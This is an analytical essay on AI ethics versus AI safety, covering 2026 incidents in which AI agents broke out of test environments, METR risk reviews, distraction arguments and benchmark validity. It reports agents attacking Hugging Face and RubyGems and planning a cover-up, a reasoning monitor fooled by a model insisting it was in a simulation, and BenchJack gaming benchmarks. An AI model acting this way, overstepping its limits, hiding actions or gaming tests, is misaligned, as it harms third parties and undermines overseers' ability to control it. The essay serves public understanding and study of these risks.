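Anthropic did not find one of the four incidents, which took place in January, until August. The company has since built monitors that block this kind of behaviour as it happens, and reports that they catch it reliably. But another new monitor, which reviews a model's written reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's insistence that it was in a simulation led the monitor to conclude that no real harm was taking place.

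Other findings count against a catastrophic reading of the incidents. Anthropic found no attempt to hide evidence, no coordination between models, and no goal beyond the assigned exercise. It believes that proper isolation from the internet would have prevented all four. The models were also running without the cybersecurity safeguards that Anthropic puts on its products.

In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, newer models took a severely harmful action less often. Mythos 5 did so about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated, so the test cannot measure how often they would do the same to a real target.

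Anthropic changed its explanation. In July it had described the incidents as closer to operational failures, and it later said it should not have relied so heavily on what the models wrote about their beliefs. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, relays a complaint from the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin that the company had also told Congress, in a letter it later walked back, that the incidents were best understood as "a consequence of the misconfiguration". Both explanations are partly right, because people left the connection open and the models used it in ways a more careful agent would not have.

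Joe Benton, who left Anthropic's safety team in August, sees such incidents as a warning of much worse. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) argues that companies are racing to build systems smarter than any person, that competition leads them to neglect safety, and that humanity may not survive. The incidents support Benton's claim about companies losing control of what their agents do. They are much weaker evidence that humanity may not survive, since people regained control each time and the damage was limited.

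### Low risk, for now

In an August 2026 report on the danger from its own models, Anthropic argued that they were unlikely to have strong abilities they could use covertly, and very unlikely to have serious hidden misalignment. METR responded in October with *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which agreed, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low.

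Their main reason was that the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

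Jurkovic and colleagues call the review relatively lightweight. They relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it redacted nothing. An outside review on these terms is better than none, but it cannot uncover facts that Anthropic failed to record.

Raji and colleagues are right that AI is not yet good enough to cause this kind of disaster, and Marklund and colleagues are right that limited capability can keep a system with a faulty objective safe. But if limited capability is the main protection, that protection weakens each time a company releases a more capable model.

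Systems could become more capable quickly. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, probably in large part because AI was helping with the research. The limit to well-specified tasks is important because proxies cause the most trouble where people cannot specify what they want. In a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again judged the catastrophic risk from the July models to be low, and also found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automating research.

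Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that models' capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale. The phase transitions that Pan and colleagues found were a small-scale example of such a change.

### Harms that add up

All of this concerns a single system, or a group of agents, doing something terrible. The philosopher Toby Ord likewise describes an existential catastrophe as one decisive event. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, calls this the *decisive* hypothesis and proposes an *accumulative* one as another route, in which many smaller harms gradually weaken society until a shock it could once have survived causes a permanent collapse. These smaller harms are the kind that AI ethics researchers study, and the paper cites the health-risk algorithm as an example of discrimination.

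Kasirzadeh illustrates the idea with a scenario set in 2040. Fake media have made public debate almost impossible, governments watch everyone, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Criminals exploit badly secured household devices, and small laboratories use AI to develop deadlier pathogens. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off electricity on three continents. Markets collapse, riots break out among people who no longer trust any source of information, and governments are too busy with their own crises to cooperate. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

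Damage accumulates only when it outpaces repair. Suppose a country's institutions can repair ten units of damage a year. They can keep up with nine units a year, but at eleven they lose one unit of resilience every year, and after twenty years an ordinary crisis may overwhelm them. A small increase in harm can therefore make a large difference, but only to a society already close to the limit of what it can repair.

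Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilisations have collapsed without humanity dying out or permanently losing its future, and replies that the modern world is much more tightly connected, as COVID-19 showed by disrupting economies and supply chains worldwide. This is a good reason to expect a crisis to spread, but a weaker reason to expect it to be permanent, because societies resumed most of their normal activity after the pandemic. If billions of people suffered and their grandchildren rebuilt, that would be one of the worst events in history but not an existential catastrophe.

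The other objection is that nobody could track so many interacting harms, so the hypothesis would be of little practical use. Kasirzadeh replies that its complexity reflects how the world works, and that regulators could look for warning signs and run simulations. But the paper does not specify the critical thresholds. Until someone specifies them, almost any run of bad news could seem to confirm the hypothesis, and it would be hard to know what would refute it.

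The scenario also relies on some very large harms, including an attack that blacks out three continents and an engineered pathogen. Biased scores and unfair surveillance make the collapse worse, but they probably could not cause one by themselves.

Even so, sceptics need a different argument against Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis than against the decisive one. They can answer the decisive hypothesis by arguing that AI agents will never be competent enough to escape control. But no system in Kasirzadeh's accumulative scenario needs to be superintelligent or to pursue a goal against its makers' wishes. People can misuse some of the systems, and others can malfunction.

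The two routes call for different precautions. For a decisive catastrophe, Kasirzadeh recommends central control of the most advanced AI, similar to the rules against spreading nuclear weapons. For an accumulative one, bodies in each sector would monitor harms and share their data, as financial regulators do when looking for risks to the whole banking system.

### What would change minds

Nobody can wait to observe an extinction, so the useful evidence concerns the steps that would lead to one.

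A sceptic should become more worried if an agent outside a test, with its normal safeguards on, pursued a harmful goal for weeks and defeated a serious attempt to stop it. The 2026 incidents fell well short of this. A sceptic should also worry more if companies or governments let agents run power grids or weapons without supervision, or if harmful shortcuts became more common as models improved, in situations the models treated as real.

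Someone who expects a catastrophe should become less worried if reviewers found that much more capable models were still low-risk because of their training or safeguards. Safety would then no longer depend on the models' weakness, which was a reason for METR's verdict. Faster correction would also be reassuring. Anthropic took about seven months to find its January incident, but a company that reliably caught dangerous behaviour within minutes would undermine the premise that people act too late. A proof that continual feedback keeps even a very capable agent safe under realistic conditions would answer much of Marklund and colleagues' argument.

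Researchers could test the accumulative hypothesis by checking whether societies are taking longer to recover from similar shocks. If power cuts, cyberattacks and market crashes became more frequent but societies recovered just as quickly, repair would be keeping up with damage.

Some of this evidence is hard to get. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies publish alignment test scores, but outsiders can hardly tell whether training has merely taught the models to do well on those tests. These scores are also proxies, and companies have strong reasons to raise them.

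Secrecy adds to the difficulty, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative about the pace of Anthropic's research, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR could publish its conclusions, but readers cannot check much of the reasoning. METR's investigation of the four break-ins may reveal more, because Anthropic has agreed to let METR see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and to let employees share confidential information with METR.

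## Whether warnings of extinction draw attention away from present harm

Many AI ethics researchers argue that warnings of extinction take attention away from harm AI is already causing, such as false accusations of fraud and biased medical scores. Someone who accepts that AI could cause a catastrophe might still want people to talk about it less for this reason. In 2023 the editors of *Nature* urged readers to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today" (quoted in *Big bang, low bar*). Emily Bender made the same complaint to the BBC in May 2026, saying that companies are telling the public to "look over here" and ignore the environmental destruction and the exploited workers (Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026)).

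The distraction argument is that present harms get less attention than they would have if nobody had warned of extinction. The argument could therefore be right even if attention to biased algorithms rose for years, because it might have risen faster without the warnings.

"Attention" can mean at least three things here. The public may worry less about present harms, funders and researchers may move to other work, or lawmakers may pass fewer or weaker rules. Any of these could happen without the others.

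The distraction argument also depends on how large the risk of extinction is. It cannot show that the warnings are false, so it has to rely on another argument for that, such as the functionality argument. Someone who puts the risk at 10% could agree that the warnings draw attention away from present harms and still think them worthwhile, provided they help reduce the risk.

### Two essays on one day

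In early September 2026, Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk joined calls to slow down AI development, saying that AI might threaten humanity's existence. In *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, published in The Intercept on 14 September, Lennard (2026) argues that these warnings, sincere or not, give the executives an easy way to avoid dealing with the damage AI is known to be doing. Lennard also calls the timing suspicious, because opposition to data centres and to AI in classrooms was growing.

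Timnit Gebru is more willing to discuss motives. In November she told Duran that executives had been stepping up the rhetoric because OpenAI and Anthropic were about to sell shares to the public and wanted defence contracts. She added that they were now using the same rhetoric as an excuse not to sell shares. Her explanation is hard to test because it accounts for both the decision to sell shares and the decision not to.

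The Nation published nearly the opposite advice on the same day as Lennard's essay. *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* (Futrelle, 2026) urges readers to be afraid and calls for aggressive regulation. Futrelle's evidence is the summer's run of break-ins by AI agents, especially the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Outside investigators found that about 1,200 agents had coordinated that attack and planned a cover-up on message boards they had secretly built. In September OpenAI confirmed that its agents had hit RubyGems, a repository of code used across the software industry. Researchers said the agents had uploaded about 2,000 malicious packages and tried to steal credentials, while OpenAI called their actions "benign".

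These incidents may be another reason for the timing of the executives' warnings, which followed weeks of news about their own companies' agents. They also make it harder to separate present harm from future harm. The break-in at Hugging Face has already harmed the company and is evidence of what more capable agents might do, so a journalist who covers it can address both.

Truthdig's *Discipline and Punish* (2026) claims that the industry uses the threat of apocalypse to misdirect its opponents as well as its regulators. If so, the opponents don't seem to have been misled for long. Two days after the November midterms, Duran wrote in his introduction to the interview with Gebru that voters had dealt Silicon Valley's ambitions "a crushing blow". Many issues affect an election, so this is only weak evidence against Truthdig's claim.

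The harms that critics describe as neglected have also changed. In 2023 Frederike Kaltheuner of Human Rights Watch named misinformation, biased training data and the loss of privacy. In 2026 Lennard wrote about data centres and AI in war. The industry built many more data centres in between, though an opponent might say that critics pick whichever harm is convenient. The change makes the argument harder to test. If newspapers now write less about biased algorithms, they may have turned to data centres, another present harm, rather than to extinction.

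### Experiments on public concern

The best evidence on public opinion comes from Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. The two University of Zurich political scientists ran three online experiments between February and June 2024, with 10,800 participants in total. One group read five news headlines, each with an opening passage, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another read about immediate harms, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times to keep the tone the same across topics.

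The extinction headlines raised participants' ratings of AI's capability to cause an existential catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. If the headlines had also distracted people from immediate harms, ratings of those harms should have fallen. The table shows how those ratings changed compared with the control group.

| Rating of immediate harms | Study 1 (3,000 people) | Study 2 (3,000 people) | Study 3 (4,800 people) |
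|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 | not asked | +0.12 |
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 10) | not asked | not asked | +0.14 |
| Likelihood within ten years (1 to 10) | not asked | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact if they happened (1 to 10) | not asked | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Hoes and Gilardi preregistered 69 hypotheses. With that many tests, three or four would appear to succeed by chance at the usual 5% threshold even if the headlines had no effect, so they adjusted their results for this. Afterward, only the +0.18 rise was clearly more than chance.

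The fall of 0.42 points is the only result that supports the distraction argument, and it narrowly missed statistical significance, with an adjusted p-value of 0.051. Participants who had just read about extinction thought that immediate harms would matter less if they happened, perhaps because job losses look small beside the end of humanity. The third experiment was larger and did not find this effect. Its results are compatible with anything from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4, so they are hard to reconcile with a fall of 0.42. But half the participants in the second experiment were British, while everyone in the third was American. Participants in the third also rated every statement instead of one chosen at random. Either difference might explain the conflicting results.

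In the third experiment, participants in every group thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones. No other team seems to have repeated the experiments. In a University of Zurich announcement, Hoes described the finding more cautiously than the paper's title does, saying that discussion of long-term risks does "not automatically" reduce alertness to present ones.

### From opinions to budgets

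Reading five headlines once is very different from living through years of coverage. A participant can also rate every danger ten out of ten without giving anything up, whereas a legislature has limited time and a foundation has limited money.

Suppose a committee has time for three bills a year and takes up the issues that worry voters most. Voters rate their concern about privacy at 8, deepfakes at 7, discrimination at 6 and extinction at 4. Then a series of warnings raises concern about extinction to 9. The committee drops the discrimination bill, although voters are as worried about discrimination as before, so a survey like Hoes and Gilardi's would not detect the distraction. The committee could still take up the discrimination bill if the warnings alarmed the legislature enough to give it time for four bills.

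Hoes and Gilardi asked some participants to rank the risks and to sign a petition, which are closer to real choices, but their test of distraction relies on the ratings. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, likewise concludes that their finding is evidence against individuals being distracted but does not settle how the warnings affect funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible.

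There is little evidence on whether warnings of extinction divert money from work on present harm. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, break the distraction argument into premises and find most of them unsupported. (Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 letter calling for a pause.) They cite an earlier analysis, which found that AI ethics organisations were still receiving funding and that Google searches for AI ethics topics had held steady or grown. This rules out a collapse in funding, but it doesn't show how much money those organisations would have received without the warnings.

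Some critics also say that extinction talk inflates investment in AI. Funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but Swoboda and colleagues offer a simpler explanation. They reason that ChatGPT attracted the investors, and that the resulting boom then made people more worried about extinction.

Whether funding for alignment comes at the expense of fairness research depends on what the donors would otherwise have funded. If a foundation moves a $1 million grant from auditing welfare algorithms to an alignment laboratory, the auditors lose $1 million. They lose nothing directly when a billionaire who would never have funded audits gives $100 million to alignment, but they may find it harder to recruit because graduate students can see that alignment has more jobs.

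Swoboda and colleagues concede that there may be some real trade-offs. A developer worried about bias might spend the next month removing prejudice from the training data, while one worried about extinction might think that useless and work on something else.

They also found limited evidence that companies steer public discussion towards future risks. That conclusion was reasonable in January 2025 but is harder to defend after the executives' appeals of September 2026. They argue that doing so would be risky for companies because frightened lawmakers tend to regulate more, but the risk depends on what the lawmakers regulate.

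### Brussels and Denver

The European Union's AI Act imposes extra duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk". The Act's definition includes harm to fundamental rights, as Verfassungsblog (2025) notes. A code of practice sets out how developers can comply, and its drafters had to decide which risks every developer must assess.

The second draft of the GPAI Code of Practice put dangers such as nuclear risks and loss of human oversight on the main list, and relegated fundamental rights to a list of additional risks to consider. The third draft, from March 2025, kept this division. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group, objected in *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) that the draft required assessment only of risks arising strictly from a model's most advanced capabilities, and made assessing privacy risks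 optional. Critics writing in Tech Policy Press argued that a model can also endanger rights simply because so many people use it.

The final code, published that July, was a compromise. According to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, its list of compulsory risks still leaves out fundamental rights. But developers must also draw up their own list of other possible systemic risks, considering factors such as a risk's social impact and whether it could spread widely.

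This is good evidence that a rule can drop a present harm while keeping a feared future one, but weaker evidence that warnings of extinction were the reason. The critics in Tech Policy Press blamed pressure from companies, which have an interest in a short list whatever is on it. Both may have contributed, if worry about dangerous capabilities gave the drafters a principle for shortening the list and companies welcomed it. Leaving discrimination off the list also doesn't make it legal, because the Act separately regulates high-risk uses of AI such as hiring.

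Colorado passed a law in 2024 to protect people from algorithmic discrimination by requiring companies to assess their systems' impact and manage the risks. Businesses complained that these duties were too broad, and in May 2026 the state replaced the law with one based on transparency, disclosure and consumer rights, according to the law firm Lathrop GPM. A supporter quoted in the Colorado Senate Democrats' *Senate Approves Legislation to Establish Colorado's Regulatory Framework on Automated Decision-Making Technology* praised the bill for protecting consumers "while not being onerous on developers".

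Digital Policy Alert reports that the new law gives people the right to have factual errors in their data corrected. That right would not have helped the patients whom the health-risk algorithm passed over, because the records of what their care had cost were accurate. An impact assessment that checked the label could have revealed the problem.

Even the weaker law, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, may not take effect on time. Musk's company xAI sued over the original act in April 2026, and enforcement was still on hold in October, according to *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026). New York's law on the safety of the most advanced AI is also due to take effect on 1 January 2027, according to AI Law Tracker.

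Those dates are weak evidence that one kind of rule is replacing the other. Businesses attacked Colorado's law because of what it would cost them, and they would have had that reason even if nobody had ever mentioned extinction. Rules against discrimination have also advanced elsewhere, as in Illinois, which amended its Human Rights Act to cover AI in employment, effective January 2026. The lawsuit still supports a narrower version of Lennard's complaint, since Musk was warning about extinction while his company fought a law about present harm.

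### The charge in reverse

People who fear extinction can make the opposite complaint, that concern about present harm delays preparation for something worse. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill on catastrophic risks from the largest AI models, arguing partly that it left out smaller, specialised models that could be just as disruptive. He also signed several bills on current problems such as deepfakes. Swoboda and colleagues cite this as evidence that talk of extinction does not dominate lawmaking. It equally supports the opposite complaint, because Newsom rejected protection against catastrophic risks partly on the grounds that the bill neglected other risks.

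But Newsom also justified his veto of the catastrophe bill by saying it could burden California's AI companies and hold back innovation. Cost to business was a stated reason for weakening Colorado's discrimination law too, and critics suspected it was a reason in Brussels. On this evidence, the industry's objections threaten both kinds of regulation more than either kind threatens the other.

*How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that a committee of Britain's House of Lords called fears of extinction exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems. The committee also said that catastrophic risks could not be ruled out, and noted that there were no early-warning indicators for them. The lack of indicators is a problem for anyone who wants to postpone the subject until the danger is closer, because nobody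 will know when it is.

Attention to present harms might also help people who fear larger ones. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who work for campaigning and policy organisations, report that messages centred on extinction have not produced sustained public mobilisation. People find their own deaths hard to think about and tend to underestimate exponential growth. Messages about jobs, relationships and mental health raise more concern, so campaigners who want AI regulated may do better to talk about those. But the resulting laws would probably deal with jobs and mental health, and might do little to stop an AI agent from escaping control.

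### Evidence that would settle it

To test whether warnings of extinction reduce public concern about present harms, researchers could repeat Hoes and Gilardi's experiment over several months, in Britain as well as the United States, and give participants a fixed sum to divide among causes. If participants who repeatedly read about extinction gave less to groups fighting present harms, and still did so weeks later, the result would give the distraction argument support it now lacks.

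To test whether warnings of extinction divert money, someone would need grant records that begin before 2023 and are sorted by purpose. If foundations that took up extinction risk then cut their grants for fairness research, while similar foundations that ignored extinction did not, that would be strong evidence of diversion. To test whether the warnings divert talent, someone could use researchers' publications to check whether people left fairness research for alignment or came to alignment from other fields.

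The most useful records on legislation are successive drafts, lobbying disclosures and committee calendars. In the European case, they might show who asked for fundamental rights to be removed from the compulsory list, and whether that person cited the danger of advanced models or the cost of compliance. Testing the reverse charge, that concern about present harm draws attention away from extinction, requires checking what lawmakers do next. A governor who vetoes a catastrophe bill because it neglects nearer risks should then sign laws against those risks, as Newsom did for deepfakes.

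Executives' motives for warning of extinction are harder to establish, since executives rarely admit to trying to divert attention. Internal company documents could show whether they planned their warnings with opposition to data centres in mind, and a court could order a company to produce those documents.

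## Where the two sides agree

People can disagree about which harms deserve attention and still agree about how AI systems fail. Shared vocabulary is weak evidence of such agreement, because both sides use the words "safety", "alignment" and "validity" but often mean different things by them. A better test is whether one side's ideas explain the other side's cases.

### Safety categories and real accidents

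In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, Raji and Dobbe (2024) matched each of three problems from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* to events outside the laboratory. The original paper had turned alignment researchers' worries into an engineering agenda. Deborah Raji also helped write the functionality argument.

One problem is safe exploration, which means letting a system learn by trial and error without doing damage. Car companies face it when they test self-driving software on public roads. In May 2016 a Tesla on Autopilot crashed in Florida because its software could not tell the white side of a truck from the sky. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona.

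Alignment researchers already had terms that seemed to apply to the two crashes. The Uber test driver was looking at a phone, which resembles what they call "absent supervision", and the Tesla driver could override the software, which they call "safe interruptibility". But federal investigators found that both cars had a safeguard that people had not used. Uber's managers could check afterwards how test drivers had behaved, but rarely did. The Tesla driver had come to rely on the automation and did not react in time.

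Raji and Dobbe conclude that people's engagement with the safeguards mattered more than the safeguards' design. The Tesla case only partly supports this, because the investigators also faulted the software for judging drivers' attention by how they handled the steering wheel. That is a poor proxy, and an engineer could replace it.

IBM's Watson illustrates scalable oversight, the problem of supervising a system when checking its work often is impractical. The M. D. Anderson Cancer Center in Houston spent $62 million over five years on a version of Watson that recommended cancer treatments. Privacy laws kept its developers from accessing patients' records, so they used official guidelines and journal articles as a proxy for clinical experience. The advice was often too general to help. No doctor trusted the tool enough to use it on a patient, and the centre closed the project.

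Watson also adapted poorly to new evidence. In 2018 American regulators approved a drug for tumours with a particular genetic mutation, based on results from 55 patients, four of whom had lung cancer. Medical bodies revised their lung cancer guidelines, but four cases were too few to change Watson's recommendations. A version of Watson for genetics did better, because genetic data are structured and consistently recorded. Raji and Dobbe suggest that machine learning suits some uses and is unsafe for others.

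The safety vocabulary fits worst when a company knowingly accepts harm to other people. *Concrete Problems* defines an accident as a harmful result that the designer did not expect. Netflix used subscribers' viewing records in a contest to improve its recommendations, then cancelled another contest after a privacy lawsuit. Raji and Dobbe doubt that Netflix would have cancelled it if American law protected video records less strongly. They fault the safety framework for its "assumption of benevolent designer intent". A more precise objective would not have protected the subscribers, because Netflix already knew what it wanted.

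Raji and Dobbe chose a few cases to fit the categories, so these cases cannot show how often the categories would fit others. But Watson is a proxy failure that both sides would recognise, and the Netflix case shows why an ethics researcher would want more than a better objective.

### When every part works

In January 2025, 96 experts published the *International AI Safety Report*, which covers the risks of general-purpose AI and the technical methods for reducing them. Dobbe's *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) replied from the perspective of system safety, an engineering discipline that studies machines together with the people and organisations around them.

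Dobbe's main complaint is that the report confuses safety with reliability. An accurate face-recognition system can reliably help a government persecute a minority. AI weather forecasts used in aviation are sometimes wrong, but flying remains safe because crews get live measurements and train for sudden changes. A developer can measure a model's reliability in isolation, but judging its safety requires knowing how people will use it.

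Dobbe also agrees with much of the report, which admits that technical methods come with no guarantees, that tests often miss hazards because test conditions differ from the real world, and that competition pushes companies to neglect risk. The report even recommends system safety, though not in its summary. The larger disagreement is over what to conclude from these problems. Dobbe calls safe general-purpose AI an oxymoron and thinks that people who run safety-critical services should often build something simpler.

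In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) extend this approach to famous disasters, including Chernobyl and the Challenger space shuttle. (AUC is a common score for how well a model separates two groups.) They argue that people knew about the hazards beforehand but failed to act because of deadlines, incentives or a culture that discouraged bad news. Abigail Jacobs, one of the paper's four authors, helped bring construct validity into fairness research.

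One of their cases is a proxy failure that didn't involve AI. Silicon Valley Bank ran a stress test that showed its bonds were vulnerable to rising interest rates. Its risk department responded by changing the model's assumptions. About two and a half years later, after interest rates had risen, the bank sold bonds at a loss and collapsed when depositors panicked.

Kroll and colleagues put the health-risk algorithm in the same tradition. They write that its developers worried about bias but did not see that their choice of proxy hid it. They also stress that accidents can happen even when every component meets its specification. Alignment researchers make the same point about reward hacking, as with the racing boat that circled for points because its reward encouraged it to. The two sides agree in substance here, which is in tension with the functionality argument that working systems are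 the less urgent worry.

Even so, Kroll and colleagues reject the idea that disaster could come "from AI" by itself. They accuse the safety field of trying to fix models when it should be studying organisations. That criticism is fair to much of the field's technical work, but less fair to its better thought experiments. In one of these, by Marklund and colleagues, an electricity-grid agent could cause a blackout only because engineers trusted its simulated tests and accepted its changes.

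### How often the two fields engage

These papers are unusual because most researchers on each side ignore the other. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh collected 3,555 papers published up to July 2025, split almost equally between ethics and safety. They had a language model, GPT-6 Luna, score each paper from 1 to 4 on how directly it engaged with the other field and on how far it combined the two fields' ideas. Of the papers with a full text, 95.4% did not engage with the other field in any depth. The other 163 fell into three groups.

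| Group | What the papers do | Ethics papers | Safety papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radical confrontation | Try to discredit the other field | 26 | 6 |
| Compartmentalised coexistence | Acknowledge the other field's concerns but keep to their own agenda | 24 | 48 |
| Critical bridging | Look for shared problems while facing disagreements | 21 | 38 |

Ethics papers were more than four times as likely as safety papers to be confrontational, though confrontation was rare in both fields. Safety papers mentioned the other field more often, but usually only in passing.

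The researchers then had another model, GPT-6.1 Sol, sort the arguments in the 163 papers into themes. The most common theme was that safety claims need good evidence. It appeared in 53 of the 71 ethics papers (74.65%) and 70 of the 92 safety papers (76.09%). Some ethics and safety papers make similar criticisms. According to one ethics paper, many benchmarks, the standard tests used to compare AI systems, never define what they measure. According to one safety paper, a tool meant to detect whether a model believes a sentence may instead be detecting whether the sentence contains a negation.

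The near-equal percentages are weaker evidence of agreement than they look. They describe only the small minority of papers that engage with the other field. The most common label within the theme was "Safety-oriented AI evaluation and benchmarking", which might apply to a paper that proposes a test as well as one that questions a test. Nobody checked the themes against an independent human reading.

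Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh checked the earlier scores on 272 papers. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, their agreement with the model began at 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration. Where they disagreed with the model, they read its reasons and sometimes changed their own scores, which raised agreement to 0.68 and 0.62. Someone who had not seen those reasons would probably agree with the model less. They also checked only 100 of the papers that the model placed in the large disengaged group. If the model misplaced 2% of that group, about 67 more papers would belong among the 163, but the sample would have contained only about two of them.

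Ethics researchers have a more general doubt about such methods. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) applies Jacobs and Wallach's kinds of validity to language models used as judges. Researchers usually defend these judges by showing that they agree with people, but agreement supports the judges only if the human ratings are sound and the task is the same. For one popular set of news summaries, people rated fluency from 1 to 5 while comparing five summaries at once. Later researchers asked models to use scales of 1 to 3 or 1 to 100, sometimes with a new definition of fluency, and still treated the human ratings as the standard.

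Roytburg and Miller used keywords and a language model to pick out 6,442 safety and ethics papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025, then mapped co-authorship among the 4,564 people who had written at least two. They report that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one camp. Within five co-authorship steps, 16.9% of pairs with one safety and one ethics researcher were connected, compared with 21.5% when they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random.

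They also warn that the link between the camps depends on very few people. The best-connected 5% of authors lay on 88.1% of the shortest paths between the camps. But the figure was still 86.4% when the camp labels were shuffled, so most of this concentration comes from the network as a whole, in which a few people write with many others.

Co-authorship cannot show whether people agree, since two strangers can reach the same conclusion separately. The sample also leaves out preprints, where much safety research appears. And the keywords don't separate the two sides cleanly. "Goodhart's law" counts as a safety term, so an ethics paper on teaching to the test could count as mixed just for naming the law.

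### Shared words with different meanings

According to Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, the two fields meet most directly on "value alignment". Roughly three in ten bridging papers discuss moral reasoning, as do roughly three in ten confrontational papers, compared with one in ten disengaged papers. Bridging papers might use a safety technique, such as a reward model, to explore whose values a system should follow. Confrontational papers express doubt that anyone can combine conflicting values into a single target.

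The two sides also often want different things from "interpretability." Ethics researchers often want an explanation that helps the person a decision affects, such as someone refused a loan who needs to know what to change. Safety researchers more often want to look inside a model so they can monitor and control it. A tool that serves one purpose well could be useless for the other.

Social scientists and computer scientists understand "validity" differently. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) explains that social scientists ask whether a test captures an abstract concept such as intelligence, while computer scientists tend to prefer things they can count easily, such as correct answers in an exam. A computer scientist may call a test sound because others can reproduce its results, and a social scientist may reply that it still measures the wrong thing.

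Researchers on both sides agree that a system can score well on a proxy while failing at the goal the proxy stands for, that tests need evidence that they measure what they are meant to measure, that developers should not be the only ones who evaluate their systems, and that some systems should not be deployed.

### High scores without success

The two sides agree most firmly about proxies, because each can accept the other's examples without changing its other views. Alignment researchers can accept that the health-risk algorithm predicted the cost of care well but the need for it poorly, and ethics researchers can accept that a program may pass its tests without working.

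Tests of AI agents provide recent examples. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (2026) describes BenchJack, a system that uses coding agents to look for ways to cheat on benchmarks. BenchJack reached near-perfect scores on most of ten popular benchmarks without solving any of the tasks. An extended version also repaired flaws, cutting the share of tasks open to cheating from nearly 100% to under 10% on four of the benchmarks.

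The agreement does not extend to remedies, because repairs like these cannot correct a badly chosen label.

### Tests of language models

Some of the researchers who applied the idea of validity to fairness have helped bring it into the testing of language models. In *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2024) extend it to the capabilities and risks of systems that generate text or images. They complain that developers often go straight from a vague concept to a test. A developer who wants to measure "harmful" advice, for example, should first decide whether that includes advice that harms only some people.

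Others have applied the idea more narrowly. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) applies it to tests of agents, and *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) applies it to red teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. The second paper argues that running the same attacks on two models does not guarantee a fair comparison.

The largest survey, *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), suggests that the problem is widespread. In it, 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Most of the benchmark papers defined what they were measuring, but 47.8% of the definitions were contested. Only 53.4% of the papers gave any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to.

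Just 16% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results. Small differences are often noise. If one model answers 82 of 100 questions correctly and another answers 80, chance could easily explain the gap. The choice of questions can also mislead. Some benchmarks borrow problems from a mathematics exam that bans calculators. The numbers in those problems are easy to work with, so a high score does not show that a model can handle harder numbers.

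In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety tests and found that 81% covered only risks that researchers had already defined, such as toxic language. Only five covered problems that were well documented elsewhere but rarely tested for, such as greater harm to vulnerable groups. Ethics researchers had studied that problem for years, so this gap is a practical consequence of the two fields ignoring each other.

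Yu and colleagues also found that 79% of the benchmarks relied mainly on pass or fail rates. They propose a correction:

estimated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real requests.

On one benchmark, Claude 3 Haiku refused 97.8% of requests about self-harm and 84.8% of requests for sexual content. But self-harm accounted for about 0.05% of real requests in a public collection of conversations, and sexual content for 5.93%. Multiplying each category's share of requests by the fraction not refused gives about one unrefused self-harm request in every 100,000 requests, and about 900 for sexual content. (The paper's table miscalculates the second figure.) One bad answer about self-harm could lead to a death, so the higher count does not make sexual content the greater danger. Frequency and severity need separate estimates, but only 36 of the 210 benchmarks distinguished levels of severity.

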